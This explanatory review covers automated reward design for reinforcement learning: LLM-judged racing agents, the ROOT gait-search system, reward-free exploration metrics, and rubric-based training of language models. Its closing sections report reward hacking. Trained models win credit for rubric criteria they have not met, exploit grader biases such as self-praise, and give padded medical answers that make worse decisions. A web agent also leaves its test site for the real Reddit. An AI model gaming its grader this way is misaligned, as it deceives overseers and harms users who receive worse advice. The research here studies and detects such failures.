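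Similarity to the experts' reward was not a good guide to quality either. Across the generated rewards, its correlation with finishing place was only −0.18. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used a different measure of similarity on robot tasks and also found weak correlations with the benchmark score (−0.08 and 0.08).

Stored preferences could also be used to set the weights. Muslimani and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, replace the count of agreements in the alignment coefficient with a smooth function, so that a learning algorithm can adjust the weights to increase it. For a pair with total rewards G₁ and G₂, the function is

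y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where y is 1 if the judge preferred the first rollout and −1 if the judge preferred the second, and α sets how sharply the function responds to a difference. The function flattens out at both ends, so a pair that the reward gets badly wrong has little influence on the weights. In the usual training method based on the Bradley-Terry formula, such pairs keep pulling hard. This could be an advantage with a judge like GPT-4.1, which mislabels perhaps one pair in five.

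A test of the method in Gran Turismo 7 used more reliable labels. Using 1,429 pairs of solo drives labelled by lap time, the method raised the reward's weight on progress from 1, the default, to 7. This cut the average lap time from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds across 552 cars. Using just 118 pairs labelled for driving style, it set the weights for overtaking and collisions and produced distinctly aggressive or timid drivers. The aggressive drivers had more collisions than agents trained on the default reward, but did not finish significantly higher.

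### Who set the conduct limits

The search needed no fitness function, but the final test used one that scored each agent by its finishing place, or as last if it broke a conduct limit. People chose the two statistics and the limits. Ma and colleagues added time off the track because they had seen some agents gain places by taking illegal shortcuts.

Ma and colleagues set the limits by training GT Sophy five times with different seeds. The longest collision time and the longest time off the track among the five became the maximums for every agent. GT Sophy therefore passes by definition, as they point out, and this biases the comparison in its favour. An equally well-behaved agent could fail. A sixth GT Sophy trained the same way would have a one-in-six chance of exceeding each limit, so it would break at least one between a sixth and a third of the time.

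That makes the full version's 10 out of 10 more impressive. It also means that two or three of the closed loop's seven failures might fall within GT Sophy's own variation, though it is unlikely that all seven do.

The limits still cover only part of sportsmanship. Collision time measures how long cars touch, so a short, hard hit that spins an opponent off the track adds little to it. GT Sophy's own reward includes a collision penalty based on an estimate of who caused the collision and on the difference in speed. Collision time can also miss blocking, one of the faults that testers found in 2021, because blocking need not involve contact. Ma and colleagues also ranked each agent's 100 races by performance and kept only the middle half, which would hide an occasional disastrous race. They used these statistics instead of the expert judges who normally assess agents for the game, so a steward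 might not approve every "valid" agent.

This way of setting limits also depends on having a well-behaved agent to measure. Ma and colleagues had none for their last two goals, which were to race in reverse and to drift as much as possible while otherwise following the rules. One search was enough for each goal. People who watched the results judged that the cars drove as described, but Ma and colleagues could not say how close either agent was to the best possible.

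## ROOT: judging gaits from video

In the racing system, GPT-4.1 seems to have chosen between agents mostly from telemetry. ROOT, short for Reward Optimization via Observable Trees, relies more on video because it designs rewards for ways of moving that people can recognise but find hard to define. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a four-legged robot that has to trot. It may learn to pull itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag. This earns a high reward for moving forward, and the training statistics may not show the problem, but a video would.

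They call the difference between what the user wants and what the policy does the behavioural gap. For a reward function r and a task T, it is

gap(r) = average of d(τ, T) over rollouts τ of the policy trained on r

where d measures how far a rollout falls short of what the user had in mind. Only the user can judge d, so ROOT never calculates the gap. It uses a video model's written criticism instead.

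Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven simulated tasks. Three are gaits for the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together, and in a pace, the two legs on the same side do. A canter has three beats: one hind leg, then the other hind leg with the foreleg diagonal to it, then the last foreleg. In two more tasks, the ant must crawl sideways like a crab or creep forward like a spider. In the last two, simpler robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, must move forward as fast as possible.

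### A search stored as a tree

ROOT first has a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, expand the user's request into a longer specification listing the physical signals that matter for the task and the failures to expect. The model then writes a few different reward functions to start the search.

ROOT trains a new policy on each reward function and films the robot from several angles. Gemini 3.1 Pro compares the videos with the specification and describes what the robot does and what is still wrong. ROOT then uses another prompt to combine this description with the training statistics into a short note on whether the latest change worked.

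ROOT stores all of this in a tree. Each record holds the reward code, the trained policy, the plan behind the change, the statistics, the video description and the note. A branch connects each reward function to the later versions based on it. ROOT also keeps failed attempts, so if a change ruins a promising gait, the search can return to the earlier version and try something else.

Three language-model roles decide what to try next. A Proposer reads the tree and suggests a reward function to revise and a change to make. A Critic looks for problems with the suggestion, and its prompt requires it to name at least one overlooked record and one weak assumption. After a limited number of exchanges, a Strategist makes the decision and writes full instructions for the coding model, which doesn't see the debate.

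ROOT prompts the Proposer to rely on measurements over the video description when the two disagree about whether the robot stayed up or moved. For example, if the robot falls after a few steps, the policy has failed even if the description sounds positive. ROOT therefore mainly needs the video to judge how the robot moves.

ROOT's prompt for the trot and the pace requires every reward function to include certain terms, one of which covers the timing of foot contacts. People had therefore already made part of the judgement about these gaits, which left the search less to discover from video than in the canter and the two ant tasks.

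### Written criticism instead of a score

When the search ends, a language model reads the descriptions of all the working policies and picks the one that seems closest to the request. ROOT's judging therefore produces written descriptions and a selected policy, whereas LEARN-Opt computes metric values and the racing system ranks agents by pairwise preferences.

Written descriptions are more useful than a bare score for revising a reward, but they are harder to compare. Gemini describes each policy separately, so "good diagonal coordination" may mean different things in different records. As in the racing system, the model that makes the final choice receives only the descriptions, so it can't detect a fault that they leave out.

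An early test found that this kind of criticism is also often wrong. Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Success is not Enough*, showed GPT-4V videos of household tasks, most of them acted out by a person holding a grabber that looked like a robot's gripper. In some, the task succeeded but something else went wrong, such as scissors being handed to someone points first. GPT-4V caught 69% of the faults that people had marked, but only 62% of its criticisms were valid. It also criticised 94% of the good videos, usually for events that had not happened. A search that continued until such a critic found no faults might never stop. ROOT avoids this by running for a fixed number of attempts.

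Comparisons worked much better. When Guan and colleagues showed GPT-4V a good video and a bad one together, it chose the good one 96% of the time. But when both were good or both were bad, it still ranked them and described a nonexistent flaw to justify the choice. This suggests that a video model could reliably reject a robot that drags its legs, but might choose between two decent trots based on a flaw that isn't there. ROOT's final comparison could be even less reliable, because it uses descriptions instead of the videos.

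Guan and colleagues also had people check whether the events in each criticism had happened. After GPT-4V used the results to revise its criticisms, 98% were valid. ROOT does something similar on a small scale when it checks descriptions against the simulator's measurements. Both experiments used models that are no longer current, and GPT-4V in particular is much older than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its error rates probably don't apply to ROOT.

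A system can also use both written feedback and scores. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a model splits the task into steps, then scores each step from 0 to 1 in every video and explains the score. The system selects the candidate with the highest average score. In one search, a humanoid pushed a box by leaning its torso against it. The model scored the step "place both hands on the box" at 0.5 and explained why, and the next reward function gave credit for pushing only while both hands were touching the box.

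### Removing the history and the video

To find out which parts of ROOT matter, Sadikoglu and colleagues ran it without the stored history, and then also without the video feedback. The table shows how closely the selected policies matched the target gait, measured from the simulator's data.

| Version | Crab-crawl | Spider-creep | Canter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ROOT | 47.7% | 35.5% | 70.5% | 51.2% |
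| No history | 3.0% | 9.6% | 19.6% | 10.7% |
| No history or video feedback | 1.0% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

Removing the history lowers performance by 40 points, and then removing the video lowers it by only 9 more. This suggests that history matters far more than video, but the comparison depends on the order of removal, because removing the history also removes Gemini's descriptions of the earlier policies' videos. Sadikoglu and colleagues did not test ROOT with its history but without any video, which would show whether a tree of code and statistics is enough.

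Lee and colleagues added video analysis to a version of Eureka, and the success rate on two tasks rose from 0.55 to 0.83. A vision-language model's rating of how well the robot followed the instructions also rose, from 0.35 to 0.82. That rating could favour a system that learns from a similar model's feedback, but the success rate came from the simulator. Video can therefore help a good deal without a tree, although this test doesn't show how much it adds to a system that has one.

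### Three judges of the finished gaits

Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with Eureka, Text2Reward, LAPP, Language to Rewards and CARD. They judged the finished policies in three ways.

For the five gait tasks, code calculated an accuracy score from the simulator's data, mainly from when each foot touched the ground. Three video models (Seed 2.1 Turbo, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.6V) rated posture and limb coordination from 1 to 5, and the published score is the average of their ratings. For the crab-crawl, the spider-creep and the canter, people also watched pairs of videos and chose the one that better matched the request.

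The first two judges often disagreed.

| Task and method | Panel's rating | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trot, ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Trot, Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| Trot, LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |
| Pace, ROOT | 4.50 | 78.4% |
| Pace, LAPP | 4.17 | 7.5% |
| Crab-crawl, ROOT | 4.44 | 47.7% |
| Crab-crawl, Text2Reward | 2.72 | 65.2% |

The panel gave ROOT an average rating of 4.14 across all seven tasks, compared with 3.56 for the best baseline, Language to Rewards. Language to Rewards had a measured accuracy below 14% on all three Go2 gaits. ROOT had the highest rating on six tasks, but tied for first on four of them.

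The panel's scores may also be biased towards ROOT, because ROOT's search used a video model's feedback and most of the baselines' searches did not. The panel doesn't include Gemini, but it does include Gemma, which is also made by Google and may share some of Gemini's errors.

### LAPP without its usual reward

*LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which did poorly on the trot and the pace, has a language model compare pairs of rollouts during training and trains a reward model on the language model's choices. The language model receives tables of numbers, such as the robot's speed, tilt and foot contacts, instead of video, because Jian and colleagues thought that models of the time could not follow fine movements in video.

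The original LAPP adds this learned reward to one written by experts:

total reward = β × learned reward + expert reward

where β sets the weight of the learned part. With both parts, LAPP trained a simulated Go2 to do a full backflip, while the expert reward alone produced an average maximum rotation of only 49°. It could also change the robot's stepping rate on request, from 1.67 to 4.54 steps a second.

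Sadikoglu and colleagues removed the expert reward from LAPP. This makes the comparison fairer, because ROOT has no such reward, but it leaves LAPP without a part it was designed to use. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the same change in *MAPL* and found that LAPP failed to learn useful walking policies. In their test, LAPP's language model agreed with an expert-written reward on only 68% of pairs. Asking about speed, stability and smoothness separately, and repeating each question, raised agreement with the matching parts of the expert reward to 88%, 76% and 98%.

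So the 0.0% on the trot is weak evidence against LAPP as its designers use it, with the expert reward. Even without that reward, LAPP had the highest measured accuracy of any method in the ROOT experiments on the canter (70.8%) and the spider-creep (54.4%).

### What the video panel misses

Averaging could partly explain the panel's rating of 3.94 for LAPP on the trot, which looks like a serious mistake. The panel's instructions define a coordination score of 3 as legs moving rhythmically without clearly matching the requested gait. A robot with perfect posture but no recognisable trot could therefore score 5 for posture and 3 for coordination, which average to 4, so the panel may have noticed that the trot was missing.

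That explanation doesn't work for Language to Rewards. Even if its posture earned a 5 from every judge, an average of 4.61 requires a coordination score of at least 4.2, so the legs mostly moved as requested.

The panel's clearest failure is in judging speed. Neither of its two ratings covers speed directly, so a tidy, slow run can score as well as a fast one. HalfCheetah's task is to run forward as fast as possible. LAPP's policy scored 3.42 on a measure based on speed and ROOT's scored 6.99, but the panel gave both 4.33. Eureka's policy scored 1.79 on the same measure, and the panel gave it 4.11.

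Speed is also hard to see in these videos because the camera follows the robot. The panel's instructions warn about this and tell the models to judge movement against the floor, but that may not be enough. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) reports that people identified camera movements correctly 98% of the time, while the best of eight models managed 24%, not far above the 17% expected from guessing. None of ROOT's judges was among the eight.

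A low frame rate can hide how a robot coordinates its legs. According to tbreak (2026), Gemini samples video at one frame per second by default. One of the Go2 policies that Jian and colleagues tested took 2.78 steps a second, so the robot would take nearly three steps between frames. The images would show its posture but not which legs moved together. Sadikoglu and colleagues don't report the frame rate for Gemini or the panel.

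More frames may not solve this. *LazySloth* (2026) tested two video models on clips a few seconds long, sampled at rates from one frame per second to every frame. On one set of clips, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B fell from 47.0% to 11.5% when it received every frame. Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller relative of the Gemma model on ROOT's panel, hardly changed.

Video models may also report movement that isn't there. In *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025), which covers videos of stroke patients, models sometimes reported that severely impaired patients had done a task correctly when they had barely moved.

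### What the contact measure misses

The accuracy score has problems of its own. For the trot and the pace, it multiplies four parts, each of which can pull the total down:

accuracy = 100 × survival × speed tracking × contact coordination × smoothness

The score is the product of four parts, so four parts at 0.9 each give 66%, and one part near zero makes the whole score near zero. A well-coordinated trot at the wrong speed would therefore score badly. Sadikoglu and colleagues reasonably treat LAPP's results as evidence that the panel's ratings can't confirm correct coordination. But they publish only the product, so readers can't tell from a low score whether coordination failed.

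For the ant, the measure checks for leg patterns that the user never requested. The crab-crawl description asks for sideways movement with coordinated legs and a low, stable body. The code gives credit when the legs on the same side touch the ground together, which is only one way to coordinate them. The spider-creep description asks for a coordinated crawl close to the ground, and the code checks for diagonal pairs. An ant that followed either description with a different leg pattern would get a low score.

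This may be why the panel rated ROOT's crab-crawl 4.44 and Text2Reward's 2.72, even though Text2Reward had the higher accuracy. An ant with its body held high could match the foot pattern and still look nothing like a crab.

The canter score is the share of detected gait cycles that have the right three beats, multiplied by survival. A robot that completed two clean cycles and then shuffled without producing another detectable cycle could score 100%.

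### What people preferred

Excluding ties, people preferred ROOT to the baselines in 51 to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task. Sadikoglu and colleagues don't give the number of raters or judgements. This matters most at the lower end, because distinguishing 51% from an even split with 95% confidence would take about 9,600 judgements, compared with about 60 for 63%.

People favored ROOT over the baselines on the crab-crawl, although Text2Reward scored higher on foot contacts. Sadikoglu and colleagues take this as a sign that foot contacts don't fully capture what people see. But the human result pools all five baselines, so it doesn't show that anyone preferred ROOT to Text2Reward.

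Suppose each baseline appeared equally often, and ROOT won 95% of its comparisons with Eureka and CARD, which both had a contact accuracy below 2% on the crab-crawl. Even if ROOT won 63% of all its comparisons, it would have won only 42% of those with the other three baselines. People could easily have preferred Text2Reward's version to ROOT's. If they didn't, ROOT must have won far less than 95% of its comparisons with Eureka and CARD.

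Either way, human ratings and the contact measure don't seem to agree closely. Some of the difference may come from the raters, since someone who has never watched a horse canter may not notice that the feet land in the wrong order. People also did not rate the trot or the pace, the gaits that gave LAPP's two oddest results.

### A trot on a physical robot

Sadikoglu and colleagues then ran ROOT's trotting policy on a real Go2, with no further training. They compared it with the manufacturer's controller and with a policy trained on a hand-written reward, running seven or eight trials for each.

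The foot sensors recorded the alternating diagonal pattern of a trot. ROOT's policy had the steadiest rhythm of the three and the most consistent timing between diagonal legs. In an ideal trot, the two diagonal feet land together, and the manufacturer's controller came closer to that on average. The consistency measure misses this difference because a robot whose hind foot always landed slightly late by the same amount would still get a perfect score.

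In the test, the gait transferred from simulation to hardware. The other automated methods' policies never ran on the real robot, so the test doesn't show that ROOT selects better trots than those methods do.

### One policy per method

All the simulation results describe the single policy that each method selected, run with three random seeds. The 0.3-point spread around ROOT's 86.8% on the trot therefore measures how much that policy varies between runs, not how much the result might change if someone repeated the whole search. In the LEARN-Opt experiments, repeated searches on the same ant task produced very different policies.

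The same limit applies to the ablation. ROOT without its history reached 3.0% on the crab-crawl, while Text2Reward, which has no tree, reached 65.2%. Some of that difference may be luck, and the 40-point effect of history could differ in another set of searches.

The methods also trained different numbers of candidates, because each followed its own usual procedure. On the crab-crawl and the canter, the two tasks with published training times, ROOT used less training time than Eureka, so its higher ratings there didn't come from longer training. CARD used much less training time than ROOT, and a longer search might have improved its results.

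## Scoring agents with no task description at all

Every system described so far starts from a statement of the goal, even if only a sentence. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, tested measures that use no such statement. They calculated three scores from recordings of agents playing video games, using only the screens and actions. They then compared these scores with the points each agent had earned and with the behaviour of human players.

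### The three measures

Input entropy measures how widely an agent's observations spread over the possible screens. If p(x) is the share of time steps on which the agent sees screen x, then

input entropy = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

with the sum over all screens. An agent that stands still in an unchanging room sees one screen all the time, so its entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. An agent that divides its time equally between four screens scores −4 × ¼ × ln ¼ = ln 4, or 1.39. One that sees the same four screens but spends 97% of its time on the first, and 1% on each of the others, scores only 0.17.

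Information gain measures how much an agent's experience reveals about the rules of its environment. For each combination of a screen and an action, the calculation begins with a belief that treats every possible next screen alike. The recorded outcomes then narrow this belief. If H stands for uncertainty,

information gain = Σ (H before − H after)

with the sum over all combinations of screen and action. Trying a new action adds to the total. Repeating a familiar one with the same result adds nothing, because Matusch and colleagues counted each distinct outcome only once. Their reason was that the games are close to deterministic.

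Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions determine what it sees next. If a is the action, x the current screen and x′ the next one,

empowerment = H(a | x) − H(a | x, x′)

Empowerment is an observer's uncertainty about the agent's action given only the current screen, minus the uncertainty that remains after the observer also sees the next screen. If an agent picks left or right at random and the two actions lead to different screens, the next screen reveals the action, and empowerment is ln 2 − 0 ≈ 0.69. If the actions have no effect, the next screen doesn't help the observer identify the action, and empowerment is ln 2 − ln 2 = 0.

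This version of empowerment gives a score of zero to any policy that always takes the same action on a given screen, even if that action is always the best one, because the first term then has no uncertainty. Other versions avoid this by calculating the most influence that any mix of actions could have.

### Seven agents and 26 recordings

Matusch and colleagues recorded seven agents. One did nothing, one acted at random, and a third trained on the task reward, which is the game's own points. The other four used ICM or RND, each with and without the task reward. Both methods reward an agent for reaching screens that a neural network predicts badly.

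The environments were the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, and a Minecraft task about chopping wood. Each agent played 100 million frames of each Atari game. Minecraft runs more slowly, so only five agents played it, for 12 million frames each. In total, there were 26 pairs of agent and game, and about 2.1 billion steps.

Matusch and colleagues shrank every screen to 8 × 8 pixels with four brightness levels to count how often each coarse image appeared. The highest input entropy in Breakout was 16.6, the score an agent would get by spending equal time on each of about 17 million coarse images.

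The recordings cover each agent's whole training, including its clumsy early attempts. Someone choosing between finished policies would want scores for rollouts recorded after training, which this experiment doesn't provide.

Human similarity is the number of distinct coarse screens that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. If an agent saw 300 screens, the players saw 100, and 50 appeared in both sets, the similarity would be 50/350, or 0.14. Neither the order of the screens nor the players' actions affects the score.

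### The correlations

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Task reward and human similarity had a correlation of 0.67 with each other.

The correlation between input entropy and task reward varied widely between games, which the combined figures don't show. It was 0.98 in Minecraft, 0.85 in Breakout, 0.28 in Seaquest and 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge. The Minecraft correlation reflects little more than the difference between playing and not playing, because the four active agents earned nearly the same reward (0.0011 to 0.0013) and the idle one earned none.

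In Montezuma's Revenge, all three measures ranked ICM without the task reward above RND with it, even though the first earned almost nothing and the second earned the most of the seven agents.

The choice of formula also mattered. Matusch and colleagues tried four versions of information gain, and three gave similar results. The fourth, which counted every repeat of an outcome, had correlations of −0.44 with task reward and −0.36 with human similarity. A user with neither measure to compare against could not tell that this version was worse.

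### Two explanations for the match with people

Input entropy and information gain correlated more strongly with similarity to human behavior than task reward did. Matusch and colleagues therefore recommend such measures over task reward for designing agents that behave like human players.

Players look around, try things out and go to places that earn no points, and the measures may capture these habits by rewarding exploration. But the measures and the similarity to human play may also both simply rise with the number of screens an agent visits. An agent that sees more screens tends to have higher entropy and has more chances to come across one that a person saw.

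The idle agent makes the second explanation plausible. It had the lowest or joint-lowest value on every measure in every game, and one extreme case among seven can produce a strong correlation. Without it, the correlation between input entropy and human similarity, recalculated from the published values, falls from 0.96 to 0.80 in Breakout, from 0.89 to 0.62 in Seaquest, and from 0.83 to 0.05 in Montezuma's Revenge. Six agents are too few for precise estimates, but the original correlation in Montezuma's Revenge seems to come almost entirely from the difference between the idle agent and the other six.

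An agent that visits many different screens can still have a low similarity to human play, because screens that no person saw count against it. The human recordings are small, at about 250,000 frames per Atari game. Matusch and colleagues also could not tell what instructions the players had received, which matters because someone trying for a high score would play differently from someone looking around.

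### One ranking for every goal

A score that doesn't depend on the goal ranks policies in the same order for every goal. An ant that runs forward and one that runs backward just as fast could have the same input entropy, information gain and empowerment. If the goal is to run forward, the first succeeds and the second fails. More generally, if policy A is better for one goal and policy B for another, any such score must be wrong about at least one of those goals.

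For some goals, the best policy has low input entropy. In Cartpole, the best policy holds the pole and cart almost still, so it sees nearly the same state throughout a run. Input entropy would rank it below a policy that lets the pole swing about.

The 2020 experiment could not reveal this problem because each game had only one task reward. Matusch and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the analysis, especially in Montezuma's Revenge and Minecraft, where a player could pursue many other aims.

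### Training on the scores

Matusch and colleagues suggested that agents trained on these measures might explore well. The correlations are weak evidence for this because none of the recorded agents had trained on these exact formulas. Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that no recorded agent showed.

Random noise is the best-known problem with these metrics. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the standard example, in which an agent finds a television showing random images. Each image is new and unpredictable, so an agent rewarded for novelty or prediction error may keep watching and stop exploring. The 2020 recordings show a mild version of this in Minecraft, where the random agent had the highest input entropy and information gain, probably because its random camera movements produced many different images.

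Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, trained simple agents on novelty, information gain or empowerment in a small grid world with slippery ice and deadly lava. The empowerment agent stayed where it started. The information-gain agent discovered the most, but it often slid into the lava while trying to learn how the unpredictable ice behaved. An agent trained on the sum of information gain and empowerment made more discoveries per death. This fits an earlier suggestion by Matusch and colleagues, who found that empowerment overlapped less with the other two measures and thought a combination might work better.

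*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that better training would not remove all of these failures. One of its examples is a machine with an alarm that rings once or never. At the start, an agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display of random digits and colours, or keep the display on. The agent can observe the alarm either way, and the display works by known rules, so inspection gives strictly more information. Yet every policy that maximises empowerment, or a reward for surprising observations, keeps the display. So does every policy that maximises a common bonus for rarely seen observations, if the scoring period is finite but long enough. In another example, maximising the entropy of visited states leads an agent to a random state that teaches it nothing.

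Information gain does better in theory. If there are finitely many possible environments and each starts with a nonzero probability, a policy that learns strictly more always has a higher total. But this guarantee requires a list of possible environments, so it doesn't cover the counting formula from 2020, under which random noise keeps adding new outcomes.

### Later tests with people, agents and flies

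Experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave different answers about which measure is best, partly because they tested different things. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) analysed how 24 adults and 26 children played Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. The players had up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal and no visible score, which removes the earlier doubt about instructions. Those with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, such as making a pickaxe. Information gain was not consistently related to success, although its correlation with entropy had been 0.95 in the 2020 recordings.

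Part of this match probably comes from how Lidayan and colleagues defined a player's state, which combines the object in front of the player, the contents of their inventory and any recent rise in levels such as health. Making a pickaxe changes the inventory, for example, so an achievement tends to create new states, which raises entropy. The researchers warn that their results depend on this definition.

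Lidayan and colleagues also trained an agent to maximise the entropy of its states. It scored below the other trained agents on all three measures, including entropy. This may be partly because the agent estimated entropy using a different representation of the game from the one they used to judge it.

In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 24 objectives of this general kind and tested how well the experience prepared them for specific tasks. Curiosity objectives, which reward prediction error or uncertainty, did best overall, though no single objective was best everywhere. In Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, the best objective reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task itself. Many objectives based on entropy or on control over outcomes gave no benefit there.

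So in nearly the same game, entropy and empowerment went along with success among recorded players, while training on related objectives often didn't help.

In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) examined whether such measures capture natural behaviour. They trained a simulated fruit fly on 20 objectives and compared it with nine real flies walking on a ball in the dark. Nine of the 20 objectives produced no turns, or turns in only one direction. DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning a set of clearly distinguishable behaviours, matched the real flies most closely. It belongs to the same broad family of objectives as empowerment, and many objectives in that family gave no benefit in Craftax. The objective that best imitates an animal may therefore be a poor guide to which experience will be useful later.

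### Empowerment in language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use empowerment to evaluate language models that browse websites or call software tools. Their estimator uses the text of each run but not the goal. Empowerment had a rank correlation with task reward of 0.39 across 16 combinations of model and type of website, and 0.71 across six combinations in a customer-service test. The entropy of visited states had lower correlations, at 0.16 and −0.71. With so few combinations, neither empowerment result is statistically significant at the 5% level.

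Song and colleagues also found cases that resemble the noisy television. In tests on a copy of Reddit, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B left the site in about 40% of its runs, often for the real Reddit. The variety of pages raised its empowerment while it was failing its tasks. In the retail part of the customer-service test, smaller models made various invalid tool calls, and the different error messages gave them higher empowerment than a larger model had.

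Empowerment may be more useful for finding important moments within a run than for ranking agents. In one test, GPT-4o had to find login details for an online shop's administration pages and enter them. Valid entries had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True empowerment is never negative, but the estimate can be.) Song and colleagues suggest using jumps in estimated empowerment to detect when an agent gains access to something important, without anyone listing the relevant actions in advance.

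## Scoring language models with automatically written rubrics

A language model trained by reinforcement learning is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next piece of text, and a rollout is a complete answer. For arithmetic or code, a program can check the answer against an answer key or a set of tests, but a request for medical advice has neither. A common solution is to have a second language model write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that request, and a third grade answers against it.

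Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria, and in the simplest version the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the grader decides that the answer meets it and 0 if not.

### A worked example

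Suppose a parent writes, "My eight-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C. What should I do?" A fever at that age needs urgent medical attention. The rubric and answers below are invented, but the weights are those Gunjal and colleagues gave their four types of criterion.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical help (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
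| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to keep the baby hydrated (optional) | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids recommending aspirin (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 2.9 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |

Answer A is a single sentence telling the parent to go to hospital. Answer B is long, well-organized advice that suggests waiting until morning. The two answers get the same score under the rubric's weights, but if all four criteria had equal weight, B would score 0.75 and A would score 0.50.

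Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. They tested this version on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors. Training with human-written rubrics produced a score of 34.8%. Model-written rubrics produced 35.9% when the model that wrote them had a reference answer, but 32.0% when it had only the request. Training on a rating with no rubric produced 23.9%. Automatic rubrics can therefore be as useful as human ones, but some of their value came from the reference answers, which many open-ended requests don't have.

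### Higher scores and worse answers

Three of the same researchers later contributed to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study of how this kind of training fails. The team trained a small model on medical rubrics with a fairly accurate grader, then had three stronger models compare its answers with those of the original model. When given the rubric, the stronger models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they chose the original model's on 78.4%.

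On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' content is partly responsible. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead.

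*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also attributes the problem to the weighted sum. Each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward however hard it is to meet, so a policy can make up for a missed decision by meeting easy criteria, as answer B does. To measure this, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the average reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

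They then trained the model, Qwen3-4B, on these rewards. Its HealthBench score on criteria specific to each case rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of doctors' criteria for whether the answer made the right decision for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. A language model graded the answers on both measures, but graders with no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. For creative writing, they overwhelmingly preferred the trained model.

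The proposed remedy, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. This raised the score for right decisions from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

The result also depends on the grouping. In the worked example, if one group covered urgent help and aspirin and the other covered warning signs and hydration, answer A would score 0.66 and B 0.34. If urgent help were instead grouped with warning signs, and aspirin with hydration, A would score 0 and B 0.41.

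### Exploiting the grader

A policy can also learn to get credit for criteria that it hasn't met. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their training with a weaker grader, GPT-4o mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit. In medicine, the share of these criteria that all three stronger models judged unmet rose from 39% to 65% over training. With the better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

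Both graders made the same three kinds of mistake, in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that were not in the answer, and treated a mention of the right topic as the specific claim the criterion required.

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added one known bias at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward was an ordinary grader's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a set format. They tried each feature on two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases.

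The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to start sooner for features that were already common in good answers. Self-praise took the longest to be exploited on both datasets, and early in training its odds of appearing were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones. It also did the most damage, and on HealthBench the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model.

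Xuekang Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs to find when exploitation starts. It had no access to the separate bonus, and its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors, which examined each step on its own, missed the problem in three of the six runs. The agent did better because a repeated phrase can look harmless in one answer and become suspicious only when it spreads.

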